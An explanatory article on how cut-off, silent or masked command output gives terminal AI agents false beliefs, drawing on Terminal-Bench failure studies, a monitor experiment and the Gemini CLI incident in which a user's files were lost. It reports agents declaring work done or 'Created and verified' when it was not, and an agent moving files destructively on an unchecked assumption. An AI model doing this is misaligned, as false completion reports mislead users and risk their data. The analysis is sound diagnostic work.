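# How cut-off and missing command output misleads AI agents working in a terminal

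## What a terminal agent sees and what it has to infer

A terminal agent is an AI system that operates a computer by typing commands, much as a programmer would. It consists of a large language model, which reads and writes text, and a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), an ordinary program that runs the model's commands on the machine and returns the results. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are widely used terminal agents. People give them jobs such as fixing a bug, installing software or configuring a server.

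The model learns about the machine only from the text returned to it. The system state is the actual condition of the machine, including its files, directories, processes, settings and databases. An observation is what the model gets after each command, and it is often incomplete. Some commands print nothing. Harnesses shorten long output, split it into pages, save it to a file or later replace it with a summary. The agent has to infer the rest. A false belief is a wrong assumption about the system state that the agent acts on. The consequences can range from a few wasted steps to lost files.

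### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the cycle works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, the user's request, and the current working directory and shell (the program that interprets typed commands). The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints a file. If it makes a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final message. The full record of a run, with its reasoning, commands and observations, is called a trajectory.

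Codex resends the earlier history with each query, so the prompt grows with every command. The prompt and the model's output must both fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window.

Long output also costs money and may make the agent perform worse. In *20k command result limit is far too little*, charles, a user of the code editor Cursor, complained that its agent could no longer read large diffs, which list the changes between two versions of code. Someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff replied that long terminal output "confuses agents" and uses many more tokens. The user disagreed, saying that when a diff is truncated, the agent "goes a bit wild trying to overcome it".

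*HarnessBridge*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, gives firmer evidence that agents can work without much of the text they accumulate. It trains a small model to pass on, compress or drop each part of the agent's history. With GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, average input fell from 9.41 million tokens to 0.99 million, and the success rate stayed at 53.9%. Some of that reduction comes from the small model also blocking commands it classes as unproductive. Still, the unchanged success rate makes it hard to argue that harnesses should pass everything through.

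### What a command gives back

A command on a Unix-like system has two output channels for text. The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) specifies standard output for conventional output and standard error for diagnostic messages. A terminal window usually shows both together, so a human reader rarely notices the difference, but a program that runs commands for a model has to collect both.

The command also returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, part of the Bash shell manual, defines zero as success and any other value up to 255 as failure. Bash returns 127 for a command it can't find and 126 for a file it finds but can't execute. The shell doesn't print this number by default, but keeps it in the variable `$?` until the next command overwrites it. Some ways of joining commands hide a failure earlier in the line.

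Harnesses differ in how they turn all this into text for the model. Many return a structured result for each command. In Bolin's example from Codex, the result has a type, an identifier linking it to the model's request, and one field of output text. In this format, the model receives the exit status only if the harness writes it into the output text.

Terminus 2, the reference agent for Terminal-Bench, works from a terminal screen instead. Its only tool, according to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, is a session in tmux, a program that keeps a terminal open so that other software can type into it and copy what appears. The model sends keystrokes and a wait time in seconds, and after the wait the harness returns the new terminal text. This lets the agent scroll, use menus and run interactive editors, but it sees only what a person at the terminal would see. After `mkdir test_dir` successfully creates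 a directory, the screen shows just the echoed command and a blank line. The model has to type `echo $?` to learn the exit status. If the wait was too short, the command may still be running when the text comes back.

Many agents read files through a viewer that shows a range of lines. Vercel, a web-hosting company, teaches this design in a tutorial on building agents. The model gives a starting point and a limit, so a 2,000-line file takes four calls to read instead of one. Vercel considers the extra calls worthwhile because one enormous read would stay in the context for the rest of the session. After the first call, however, the model has seen only a quarter of the file.

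### Different states, the same text

Researchers usually treat agents like these as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions without seeing the environment's full state. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) credits the formalism to Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). In the version that *NeSyFS* (2026) uses, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on both. Even with a better harness, the agent would still see only part of the state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company's digital workspace, with millions of documents plus service configurations and logs, which no context window could hold even if the agent had permission to read it all.

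For a terminal it helps to split the observation into two steps. Let *s* be the system state and *c* the command. Running *c* produces a full result *r*(*s*, *c*), made up of both text channels and the exit status. The harness then applies its own rule *h* to that result, and the model receives

*o* = *h*(*r*(*s*, *c*)).

Two different states *s*₁ and *s*₂ look the same to the agent whenever *h*(*r*(*s*₁, *c*)) = *h*(*r*(*s*₂, *c*)). This can happen because the command gives the same result in both states (*r*) or because the harness discards the part of the result that differed (*h*).

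Suppose an agent runs `find -name settings.yaml` to check whether a project already has that file. According to GNU's *8.1 Invoking find*, the program searches the current directory if the user names no other, and exits with status zero if it processes all the files it matches successfully. The search therefore prints nothing and returns zero if the shell is in the project directory and the file doesn't exist, but also if the file exists and the shell is in some unrelated directory. Even a harness that passes on all the output and the exit status would give the model the same observation in both cases.

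An agent that reads the empty result as "no such file" may create the file a second time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shell is in the wrong directory, where the search always comes back empty, and a 90% chance that it is in the right one, where the file exists half the time. An empty result then has a total probability of 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55, and it raises the chance that the shell is in the wrong directory from 10% to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%. The empty output should therefore make the agent *more* suspicious of its location. The agent can resolve this with a quick state check, a command that reads the system state to test the agent's assumptions about it. Here `pwd`, which prints the current directory, would show whether the shell is in the right place.

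The harness can also discard information that a command provides. Suppose the agent runs `grep timeout config.ini` to look for a word in a file. GNU documents three exit statuses for `grep`: 0 if it selects a line, 1 if it selects none, and 2 if an error occurs. If the file doesn't contain the word, `grep` prints nothing and exits with status 1. If the file is missing, it prints an error message to standard error and exits with status 2. A harness that returned only standard output would give the model an empty string in both cases.

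### Where information drops out

Between the machine and the model there are six places where a fact can go missing, roughly in this order:

- The command never prints it. Successful `cd` and `mkdir` commands are normally silent, and `find` does not mention the directories it had no reason to search.
- The harness never captures it. It may ignore standard error or the exit status, copy the screen before a slow command has finished, or miss lines that have scrolled out of view.
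- The harness cuts it. Truncation means shortening an observation to a size limit before the model sees it, and it can remove the beginning, the middle or the end.
- It is on a later page, as with the remaining 1,500 lines in Vercel's example.
- It is in a file. Offloading saves long output to disk and gives the model a pointer or a preview, so the agent has to open the file to learn what is in it.
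- A summary has replaced it. Compaction swaps earlier parts of the trajectory for a shorter account to free space. Terminus 2 does this by default when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain free, so a detail that the model did see can disappear afterwards.

With the last four, the harness can leave a trace of what it did. A truncation notice is a message to the model that output is missing, and better designs include how to get the rest. *Terminal output truncated*, a thread on Cursor's forum, quotes a notice that about 85 KB had been dropped from the beginning. Other tools have cut text without a notice. rtk-ai's *passthrough_max_chars truncates output silently (no marker)* (2026), a bug report on a tool that shortens command output, describes a request for the log of a branch with 252 commits (saved sets of changes). Only about 50 lines came back, with no sign that anything was missing, and an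 automated agent misjudged the extent of the work as a result. Vercel calls silent truncation worse than no truncation, which seems right for a case like this one, because the agent can't tell a shortened list of commits from a complete one.

An agent can misread output even when none of it is missing. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses. In one run, an agent tried to create a shared directory under `/srv` with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. The output was `sudo: not found`, which meant only that the program wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the directory somewhere else. It had received the whole message, so changing the output limits would not have helped.

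Zhao and colleagues attribute 4.4% of decisive errors, those that determined a run's failure, to misread output, and another 4.1% to carrying on despite contrary evidence. Their largest category, at 30.7%, is the false premise, in which the agent acts on an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. This category covers unchecked assumptions of every origin, including the `sudo` case, so the 30.7% is not the share of failures caused by missing output.

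### Terminal-Bench

Those runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for terminal agents and the source of much of the evidence on how they fail. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it is a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each task as a written instruction, a Docker container (an isolated environment that keeps the agent from harming anything outside it), a set of automatic tests and a worked solution.

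Terminal-Bench's first release, in May 2025, had 80 tasks. Version 2.0 has 89, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* records repairs to 28 of them. Version 3.0 introduced a harder set of 74. Version 4.0, which Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes as a maintenance release, removed eight of those, leaving 66. Scores can't be compared across versions. Terminal-Bench reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model passed 83.8% of version 2.1 and 33.8% of version 3.0. Zhao and colleagues started from a pool of 240 tasks and kept the 89 for which they had runs from every combination of model and harness.

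The tests grade the state the agent leaves behind. In version 2.0, they check the agent's final container. From version 3.0, the harness copies the agent's files into a separate container and tests them there, which prevents some ways to cheat. The agent gets no credit for sensible intermediate steps or for announcing that it has finished. This makes the pass rate hard to game, but also means it doesn't show whether the agent held false beliefs. A run can fail because the agent was in the wrong directory from its second command onwards, or pass because the agent happened to guess right about an empty result. Only the trajectory distinguishes these runs from other failures and passes.

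## A wrong directory that went unnoticed for seventeen steps

Zhao and colleagues examined 1,794 trajectories to find out when and why runs go wrong. In one of them, on a task called git-workflow-hack, GPT-5 tried to move into a Git repository, a directory whose history the program Git tracks. It saw no error, assumed the move had worked and built a whole website in the wrong place. The command probably had nothing to print, so this could happen without the harness, Terminus 2, cutting any text.

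### The run

The shell was in `/app`. The agent planned to find the repository's `.git` directory, where Git keeps its records, and to move into the repository before building the site. At step 2 it sent this line:

```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

The agent saw no output and assumed success. At step 6 it checked the name of the current Git branch (a line of development) and tried to create one called `main`. The published trajectory again shows no output. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote every page of the site in `/app`. None of those 16 steps produced an error, since writing a web page doesn't require a repository. At step 23 it ran `git add -A`, which selects all the files for the next commit, and got an error saying that the current directory was not a repository.

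According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent made the decisive mistake at step 2, and the run was beyond saving by step 6. They count 17 steps from step 6 to step 23, when something first contradicted the mistake. Counted from the mistake itself, the gap is 21 steps.

### A command that succeeded and went nowhere

Zhao and colleagues describe the `cd` at step 2 as failing silently, but judging from the command as printed, it appears to have succeeded. `find . -name .git` lists everything called `.git` in or below the current directory, and `head -1` keeps the first line. `dirname` then strips the last part of the path, so `./site/.git` becomes `./site`, and `cd` moves there. If `find` finds nothing, `dirname` receives an empty string and returns `.`, the shell's name for the current directory. The shell then runs `cd .`, which prints nothing, returns exit status zero (success) and leaves the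 working directory unchanged.

This interpretation rests on one printed line, but it explains the lack of an error message better than a failed `cd` does. Terminus 2 copies the terminal screen, including any error messages, so a `cd` to a missing directory would normally have shown the model an error.

The agent would have seen the same blank result in at least three situations. The table compares them and shows what two possible state checks would have printed. The directory name `site` is invented.

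| Where the repository is | `find` returns | Shell ends up in | Output and exit status | `pwd` prints | `git rev-parse --show-toplevel` prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/app/site` | `./site/.git` | `/app/site` | none, 0 | `/app/site` | `/app/site` |
| `/app` itself | `./.git` | `/app` | none, 0 | `/app` | `/app` |
| Somewhere else, or nowhere | nothing | `/app` | none, 0 | `/app` | an error |

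The full result *r*(*s*, *c*) is the same in every row, so the agent couldn't have told the rows apart even if the harness had passed on everything, including the exit status. `pwd` would have shown that the shell hadn't moved. That should have worried an agent that expected a subdirectory, but it would also be the correct output if the repository were `/app` itself. `git rev-parse --show-toplevel`, which prints the top directory of the repository the shell is in, would have shown the error directly.

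The agent could also have run `find . -name .git` as a separate command, seen that the result was empty, and wondered why. Because the command was nested inside others, the empty result went straight to `dirname`, which turned it into a usable path. The current directory may also have been on the screen already, since many shells show it in the prompt, though the published figure has only a bare `$`.

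Other commands can also return zero without doing what the agent wanted. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) uses the term "false return" for a call that ends with status zero although the requested action never happened. In its tests, 18 of 156 command lines that normally prompt the user gave false returns when the input was closed so that nobody could answer. `rm -i`, which asks before deleting each file, left the files in place. `cd .` differs slightly because it did exactly what the agent typed, but checking the exit status would not have helped in either case.

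A state check can also go wrong if it shares the agent's mistake. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a command-line agent that did not treat the directory it ran in as its workspace. Asked to create a file in the current directory, it put the file in a scratch directory of its own and reported "Created and verified". An automatic check on the intended workspace found no change and rejected the agent's work four times. The experimenters nearly reported this as a weakness of the product before tracing it to their own configuration. Similarly, if GPT-5 had listed the files in `/app` at step 22, it would have found every page it expected.

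### The missing error at step 6

Step 6 was also silent, which the empty `find` result does not explain. The agent should have seen some text whichever directory it was in, because both Git commands in that step normally print a "not a git repository" error outside a repository, and `git checkout -b main` normally prints a message about switching to the new branch inside one.

The published figure may leave text out. Its version of the error at step 23 is shorter than Git's usual message, so it seems to have been condensed. Terminus 2 may also have copied the screen too early, since it waits only as long as the model tells it to. In Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs that used a terminal multiplexer, as Terminus 2 does, Yang and colleagues found that 6.0% of 205,500 calls had not returned at the time of observation, and 56.1% of the runs had at least one such call. But a condensed figure seems more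 likely, because Git reports this error almost at once and late text would normally appear in the next observation.

If Git's error was on the screen at step 6, the agent overlooked a plain warning, and the first visible sign of the problem came at step 6 rather than after 17 silent steps, at step 23. If the harness lost the error, output went missing twice in one run, for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues have released their annotated dataset, and the raw trajectory should show which happened. The analysis of step 2 holds either way.

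### How early runs go wrong

Zhao and colleagues ran seven models in three harnesses on 240 tasks. Of the 5,040 possible runs, they collected 3,843, because the rest ended abnormally or never finished. They analysed 1,794 of these, covering 89 tasks and more than 63,000 steps, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Three of the models are closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four have openly available weights (Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B). All seven date from 2025, and their pass rates, between 19% and 45% depending on the harness, reflect that generation of models.

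Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run and cited its evidence. Two people then independently checked every failed run and settled the final labels. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) of 0.83 for the causes of failure and at least 0.94 for the timing. However, both worked from the same draft, which may have made them agree more often.

They marked three points in each failed run. The *decisive error* is the step that determined the failure, judged in hindsight from the whole trajectory. *Lock-in* is the point after which the agent never recovered. The *first visible sign* is the earliest observable evidence of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Compared with these medians, the decisive error in git-workflow-hack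 came unusually early and the first visible sign unusually late.

The time available for a correction varies widely. The median gap between decisive error and lock-in is one step, and 39% of decisive errors left no step at all, but 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. (The median step for decisive errors and the median step for lock-in are five apart, but that isn't the same as the median gap within runs.) Zhao and colleagues observed only that these agents did not recover, and they point out that this doesn't prove recovery was impossible. A stronger model might make the same early mistake and still pass. GPT-5 finally learned at step 23 that it was outside a repository, and nothing in the published excerpt rules out moving the finished pages into one at that point.

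More steps alone seem to help little. *CodeTracer* (2026), the project that supplied 71.4% of the runs, measured success under different step limits on five coding benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. GPT-5 solved 47.1% of the tasks within 40 steps and did no better with a limit of 150 or more. The other four models gained between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points with the extra steps. Agents that had settled early on a wrong hypothesis often spent the extra steps on redundant exploration and trial-and-error edits. These findings agree with the timing results but don't independently confirm them, because the two projects share an author and many runs.

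A command that silently waits for input can use up a run's time, and the agent may see nothing that distinguishes it from a slow command. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally, so any runs that ended this way would have been dropped before labelling.

### What counts as an epistemic error

Zhao and colleagues sorted the 1,184 decisive errors by what triggered them:

| Class | Trigger | What happened | Share |
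|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | It misinterpreted output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It carried on despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
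| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the subject or the tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable plan but could not carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Something outside the agent's control stopped it | 8.8% |
| | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

The epistemic class is the largest for all 21 pairings of model and harness, ranging from 44% of failures for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus 2. An error is epistemic if the agent already had the information needed to avoid it but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted that information, so the 57.9% doesn't measure how many failures better output would prevent.

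Information can be "available" in two quite different ways. In the `sudo: not found` case, the decisive words were on the screen. In git-workflow-hack, at least at step 2, the fact was on the machine, but the agent would have had to run a command to get it. Routine state checks could have caught the wrong directory. The published account of git-workflow-hack does not identify what triggered the error, which was arguably either a false premise or a misreading of empty output.

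None of the nine triggers is "the harness cut the output". If an agent saw half a log and assumed the rest was fine, an annotator might reasonably have chosen false premise, premature action or output misreading. Even adding up those three rows wouldn't give an upper limit on truncation's share, because a missing line can also look like a gap in the agent's knowledge.

In the published figures, averaged over the seven models, epistemic errors make up about 62% of failures in Terminus 2, 58% in MiniSWE and 54% in OpenHands. Terminus 2, which offers only a terminal screen, has the highest share, but it also has the highest average pass rate, at 38%, compared with 34% for OpenHands and 30% for MiniSWE. The three harnesses differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the screen, but seeing only a screen doesn't appear to have been a serious handicap.

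### Error messages in successful and failed runs

Zhao and colleagues found observable error signals in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones. But agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

Part of that contrast may come from how it was measured. A failed run counts as responding only if the agent responds before lock-in, and the first visible signal typically comes after lock-in. GPT-5 had no recorded error to respond to before step 6. If the 37% is a share of all failed runs with a signal, that group includes many agents that saw the signal too late, as well as those that ignored it. Inattention probably explains some of the 55-point gap, but perhaps not all of it.

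In 71% of the runs that passed, the agent also made at least one error but recovered, typically in 5 steps. Failed attempts at recovery typically took 12. The 71% may be somewhat high because *CodeTracer* removed successful runs of fewer than ten steps before labelling its data. If the reused runs came from that filtered set, the sample has too few short, error-free successes.

After lock-in, only 18% of failed runs stopped promptly. Another 28% spent most of their remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. The largest share of steps after lock-in, 39%, went to repairing the wrong problem, which was the main activity in 24% of failed runs. In these runs, the agent had noticed that something was wrong but had misdiagnosed it.

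In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave agents 330 tasks on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work. They analysed the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 73.6% of the tasks. Nearly all its tool calls (97.3%) used `curl`, a program that sends requests to web services. Here too, errors were about as frequent in failed tasks as in successful ones, whether they were rejected requests, `curl` failures or shell errors. They conclude that the agent generally recovers from individual errors and that tasks fail because it stops making progress.

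That is useful evidence against blaming unreliable tools, and it comes from a newer model than any of Zhao's seven. But it provides little evidence about missing text. The classification counts an empty response as a failure, but it counts a valid response as a success even if the output limit cut it short. If the harness cut the record an agent needed, the task could fail without any error being counted.

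In one group of ServiceNow tasks, a success code hid the fact that nothing had changed. ServiceNow lets an administrator "impersonate" another user, which means using the platform as that person would. The terminal agent sent a request to what looked like the right address for this and got back HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. The impersonation never took effect, because it depended on cookies stored in a browser session. As with `cd .`, the agent could tell that its request had succeeded, but not whether the system was in the state the task required. Terminal agents failed all ten of these tasks with each of the four main models tested, while agents that worked through a browser succeeded 95% of the time.

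### Catching the mistake during the run

Visible signs of trouble come late, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether a second model could spot it sooner. Their monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read only the beginning of a run and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. They tested it on 2,659 partial trajectories from 600 runs, half of them failures.

The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that had locked in. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. It flagged just 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, when a warning would have been most useful. False alarms were rare, at 2% to 3% for the early parts of successful runs, so the monitor could be used to stop some hopeless runs, but it can't be relied on to save them.

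Knowing the requirements helped most with errors that look like normal work. Detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of environment problems, which tend to be obvious from the agent's behaviour, rose only from 38% to 42%. For git-workflow-hack, even the full requirements might not have been enough to detect the error. Steps 7 to 22 look like an agent building a website, and a monitor that reads only the trajectory gets the same blank result at step 2 as the agent did. A monitor allowed to run `git rev-parse` could have settled the question at step 3.

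A monitor did better on a different kind of task in *Last Step Matters* (2026), where GLM-5.1 monitored GLM-4.7 as it searched the web for answers to hard questions. Halfway through a run, the monitor's risk scores reached an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) By the end, the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor. Repeated fruitless searches give a monitor evidence of trouble that is missing from sixteen uneventful steps of page-writing.

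Even with a complete trajectory, models have trouble finding the mistake. When *CodeTracer* gave GPT-5 the raw logs and asked for the incorrect steps, the model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of wrong steps found, was 18.8%. *CodeTracer* also reorganised the log into a tree that separates commands that only look at the system from commands that change it, which raised the score to 48.0%. Every model tested had a higher success rate on tasks it had previously failed when it retried them with the resulting diagnosis and the same step and token budget.

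## Gemini CLI and the directory that was not created

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta lost a folder of files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. According to Slashdot, Gupta is a product lead at the security company Cyware, not a developer, and was experimenting with "vibe coding", or building software by describing it to an AI. The agent tried to create a directory, assumed that this had worked and moved the files there. GPT-5 made a similar assumption in git-workflow-hack, but the only consequence was a failed benchmark task.

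### The request and the commands

Gupta reported the loss in issue 4586 on Gemini CLI's bug tracker and posted a log of the session. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* links to both. Vanlightly read the transcript and describes the sequence of events in *Remediation*. Hacker News commenters quote some of the commands in a thread that the website frontpage reproduces.

Gupta asked the agent to rename its current folder to "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create `anuraag_xyz project` in the parent folder, which the shell abbreviates to `..`, and then ran this command:

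```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

One commenter pointed out that `move *` moves only files and leaves subfolders behind, which would explain why the agent still found folders there and then moved them separately. The agent next listed the source folder, saw no files and reported that this part of the job was complete. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the moves. The agent then looked for the files in a directory that did not exist.

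The agent checked the source folder, but that folder is empty whether the move succeeds or destroys the files. Listing the destination would have shown which had happened.

### Gupta's explanation and its problems

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarises Gupta's analysis of the loss, which begins with how `move` on Windows can also rename files. If `target` is an existing directory, `move a.txt ..\target` puts the file inside it. If nothing called `target` exists, the same command turns `a.txt` into a file called `target` in the parent folder. Moving `b.txt` the same way then replaces that file, and moving `c.txt` replaces it again, so only the contents of `c.txt` remain even though each command succeeds.

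Gupta admitted to knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and to writing the analysis with the help of AI. Several commenters looked for this behaviour on the Microsoft page that Gupta cited and didn't find it there. Renaming a single file does work as Gupta described, but the command that the agent ran used a wildcard, `*`, which matches many files at once. The commenters' tests and descriptions give these results when the target doesn't exist:

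| System | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | `move a.txt ..\target` | The file becomes `..\target` |
| Windows | `move a.txt ..\target\` | An error, and the file stays put |
| Windows | `move * ..\target`, several files | Disputed |
| Linux | `mv a.txt ../target` | The file becomes `../target`, exit status 0 |
| Linux | `mv a.txt b.txt ../target` | An error, and both files stay put |

On the disputed row, one commenter wrote that Windows won't move multiple files to a single file, and another wrote that it creates the missing directory. They can't both be right, but neither behavior would destroy anything.

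Overwriting is still possible if the agent moved the files one at a time, and Vanlightly describes a separate move for each file. But `move` normally prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, except when it runs from a batch file (a saved script of commands). A commenter suggested that Gemini CLI might run its commands that way. The shell also matters. The incident database calls the log a PowerShell conversation, and in PowerShell `move` is short for `Move-Item`, which won't replace an existing file without `-Force`. But Gupta may only have started Gemini CLI from a PowerShell window, while the harness ran its commands in another shell.

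A more serious problem with the overwriting explanation is that the last file is missing. If each move had overwritten the previous file, the last one should have remained in the parent folder as `anuraag_xyz project`, but one commenter noted that the command output showed no such file. Moving subfolders should also have left something there, because the first would have taken the new name and any others would have gone inside it. The claim that files were lost rests on Gupta's report. Overwriting is a plausible explanation for the loss, but it doesn't fit all the evidence.

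It is also unclear why `mkdir` failed. One commenter guessed that Gemini CLI had blocked access to the parent folder because it was outside the project, and the agent did say repeatedly that it could only work inside the project directory. But the same restriction should also have stopped the moves.

In an explanation that many people quoted as a confession, the model wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the later moves as successful, sending the files to an unknown location. This was a guess based on a review of its earlier commands, which couldn't show what the file system had done with the files. Another commenter defended asking agents for such explanations, because the model can sometimes see output that the user can't. Asking may help show whether an error message reached the model, but it can't supply an observation that nobody made.

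Gemini CLI's false belief that the directory existed is the best-supported part of the story. Gupta and Vanlightly both describe it, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on how the files disappeared.

### How a failure becomes a zero

Vanlightly does not say whether the model received an error message or an exit status from `mkdir`. Even a harness that always reports the exit status can report the wrong one, because a shell returns a single number for a whole command line. In Bash, `false` is a command that does nothing and returns 1, which makes it convenient for showing what happens to a failure:

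| Command line | Returns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `false` | 1 | The command failed |
| `false \| tail -n 20` | 0 | A pipe returns the status of its last command |
| `set -o pipefail; false \| tail -n 20` | 1 | With `pipefail`, a failure anywhere in the pipe counts |
| `false; echo done` | 0 | `;` runs the next command regardless |
| `false && echo done` | 1 | `&&` runs the next command only after a success |
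| `false \|\| true` | 0 | `\|\|` runs `true` after a failure, and `true` succeeds |
| `false &` | 0 | The shell starts a background job and doesn't wait |
| `ls missing 2>/dev/null` | 2 | The status survives, but the error message is gone |

`tail` keeps the last lines of its input and `head` keeps the first, and piping a command into either one hides the command's failure. With `pipefail` on, `head` can also cause a false failure. It exits once it has printed enough lines, and if the earlier command is still writing, the system normally kills that command. Bash then reports exit code 141 even though nothing went wrong.

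An agent can get a background job's exit status later with `wait $!`, but it has to remember to run that command. The harness may also end the job before then. Yang and colleagues had a Claude Code sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task) launch a test program that recorded its own activity. The program ran to completion when launched with `&` or with `nohup`, which keeps a program running after its terminal closes. When launched in Claude Code's own background mode, it ended without notice when the sub-agent returned.

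PowerShell keeps two separate variables. `$?` is true or false depending on whether the last command succeeded, while `$LASTEXITCODE` holds the number from the last external program:

```
cmd /c exit 3       # $? is False, $LASTEXITCODE is 3
Get-Date            # $? is True,  $LASTEXITCODE is still 3
Get-Item missing    # $? is False, $LASTEXITCODE is still 3
```

`mkdir` in PowerShell uses a built-in command, so a failed `mkdir` leaves `$LASTEXITCODE` unchanged. If the previous external program succeeded, a harness that reads only this variable will report an exit code of zero even though the directory was not created.

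### A failed test run that reports success

Suppose a project's test script prints these five lines and returns 1:

```
test_login ... ok
test_refund ... FAILED
test_search ... ok
Report written to report.html
Finished in 4.1 s
```

To keep the output short, the agent runs this line:

```
./run_tests.sh | tail -n 2 && ./deploy.sh
```

`tail` prints the last two lines and returns zero. The `&&` checks only the zero from `tail`, so the shell deploys the broken version. The model then sees that the tests finished and wrote a report. Many test programs print the number of failures at the end, and their output would at least contradict the zero status.

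With `pipefail` on, the pipe would return 1 and the deployment would not start, though the model still wouldn't know which test had failed. A better line saves everything and prints the status straight away:

```
./run_tests.sh > test.log 2>&1; echo "exit status: $?"; tail -n 2 test.log
```

This prints `exit status: 1` and the last two lines, and the agent can look up the failed test in `test.log`. The whole command line still returns zero because `tail` comes last.

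Agents sometimes shorten output this way without being asked. In *Composer Output Tail Truncation* (2025), a Cursor user reported that its Composer 1 model kept adding a 20-line `tail` to commands such as `npm run tests`. The user objected to losing the rest of the output, which was missing even from the terminal window. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that the agent shouldn't do this unless it was deliberately limiting output, and asked for examples. The thread closed without a diagnosis. Neither side mentioned the exit status, but unless `pipefail` was on, the added `tail` would also have made a failed test run return zero.

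Yang and colleagues found a few real cases of this masking when they replayed commands from Terminal-Bench 2.0 that had stopped to wait for input. Seventy of the commands waited again, and closing the input made all 70 return. Forty-one of them exited with status zero, but 12 of those 41 hadn't done their work and another 6 had printed a failure that a pipe masked. All of these commands had already got stuck once, so 6 in 41 is not an estimate of how often pipes mask failures in ordinary commands.

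### Reporting the exit status

The simplest remedy is for the harness to return the exit status in a separate field from the output text. This uses a few more tokens per command and requires some work on the harness, but it lets the model tell whether a command that printed nothing succeeded or failed.

For pipes, the harness needs either `pipefail` or Bash's `PIPESTATUS`, which lists the exit status of each command in the pipe. For the test script piped into `tail`, that list would be `1 0`. Reporting the list keeps a harmless 141 from marking the whole line as failed, but the model then has to interpret the numbers. A non-zero status doesn't always mean an error. For example, `diff` returns 1 when two files differ, which may be what the agent wanted to know.

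The model can also overlook the exit status, so it is safer to join `mkdir` and `move` with `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeds. If `mkdir` had returned a non-zero status in Gupta's session, the moves would not have started, whatever the model believed. `&&` works in the older Windows command prompt and in PowerShell 7, but PowerShell 5.1, which comes with Windows, rejects it as a syntax error.

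### Checking the state after a change

The other remedy is a state check. Gupta's analysis faulted the agent for never making a "read-after-write" check, in which it would have looked for the new directory before using it. In the Windows command prompt, this would do:

```
if exist "..\anuraag_xyz project\" echo directory exists
```

A check like this doesn't depend on the exit status, so it also works when a command returns zero without doing what it was supposed to do. It requires an extra command and, unless the agent adds the check to the same line, another query to the model. The agent also has to choose the right thing to check. For example, it should count the files in the source before the moves and confirm afterward that the destination holds as many.

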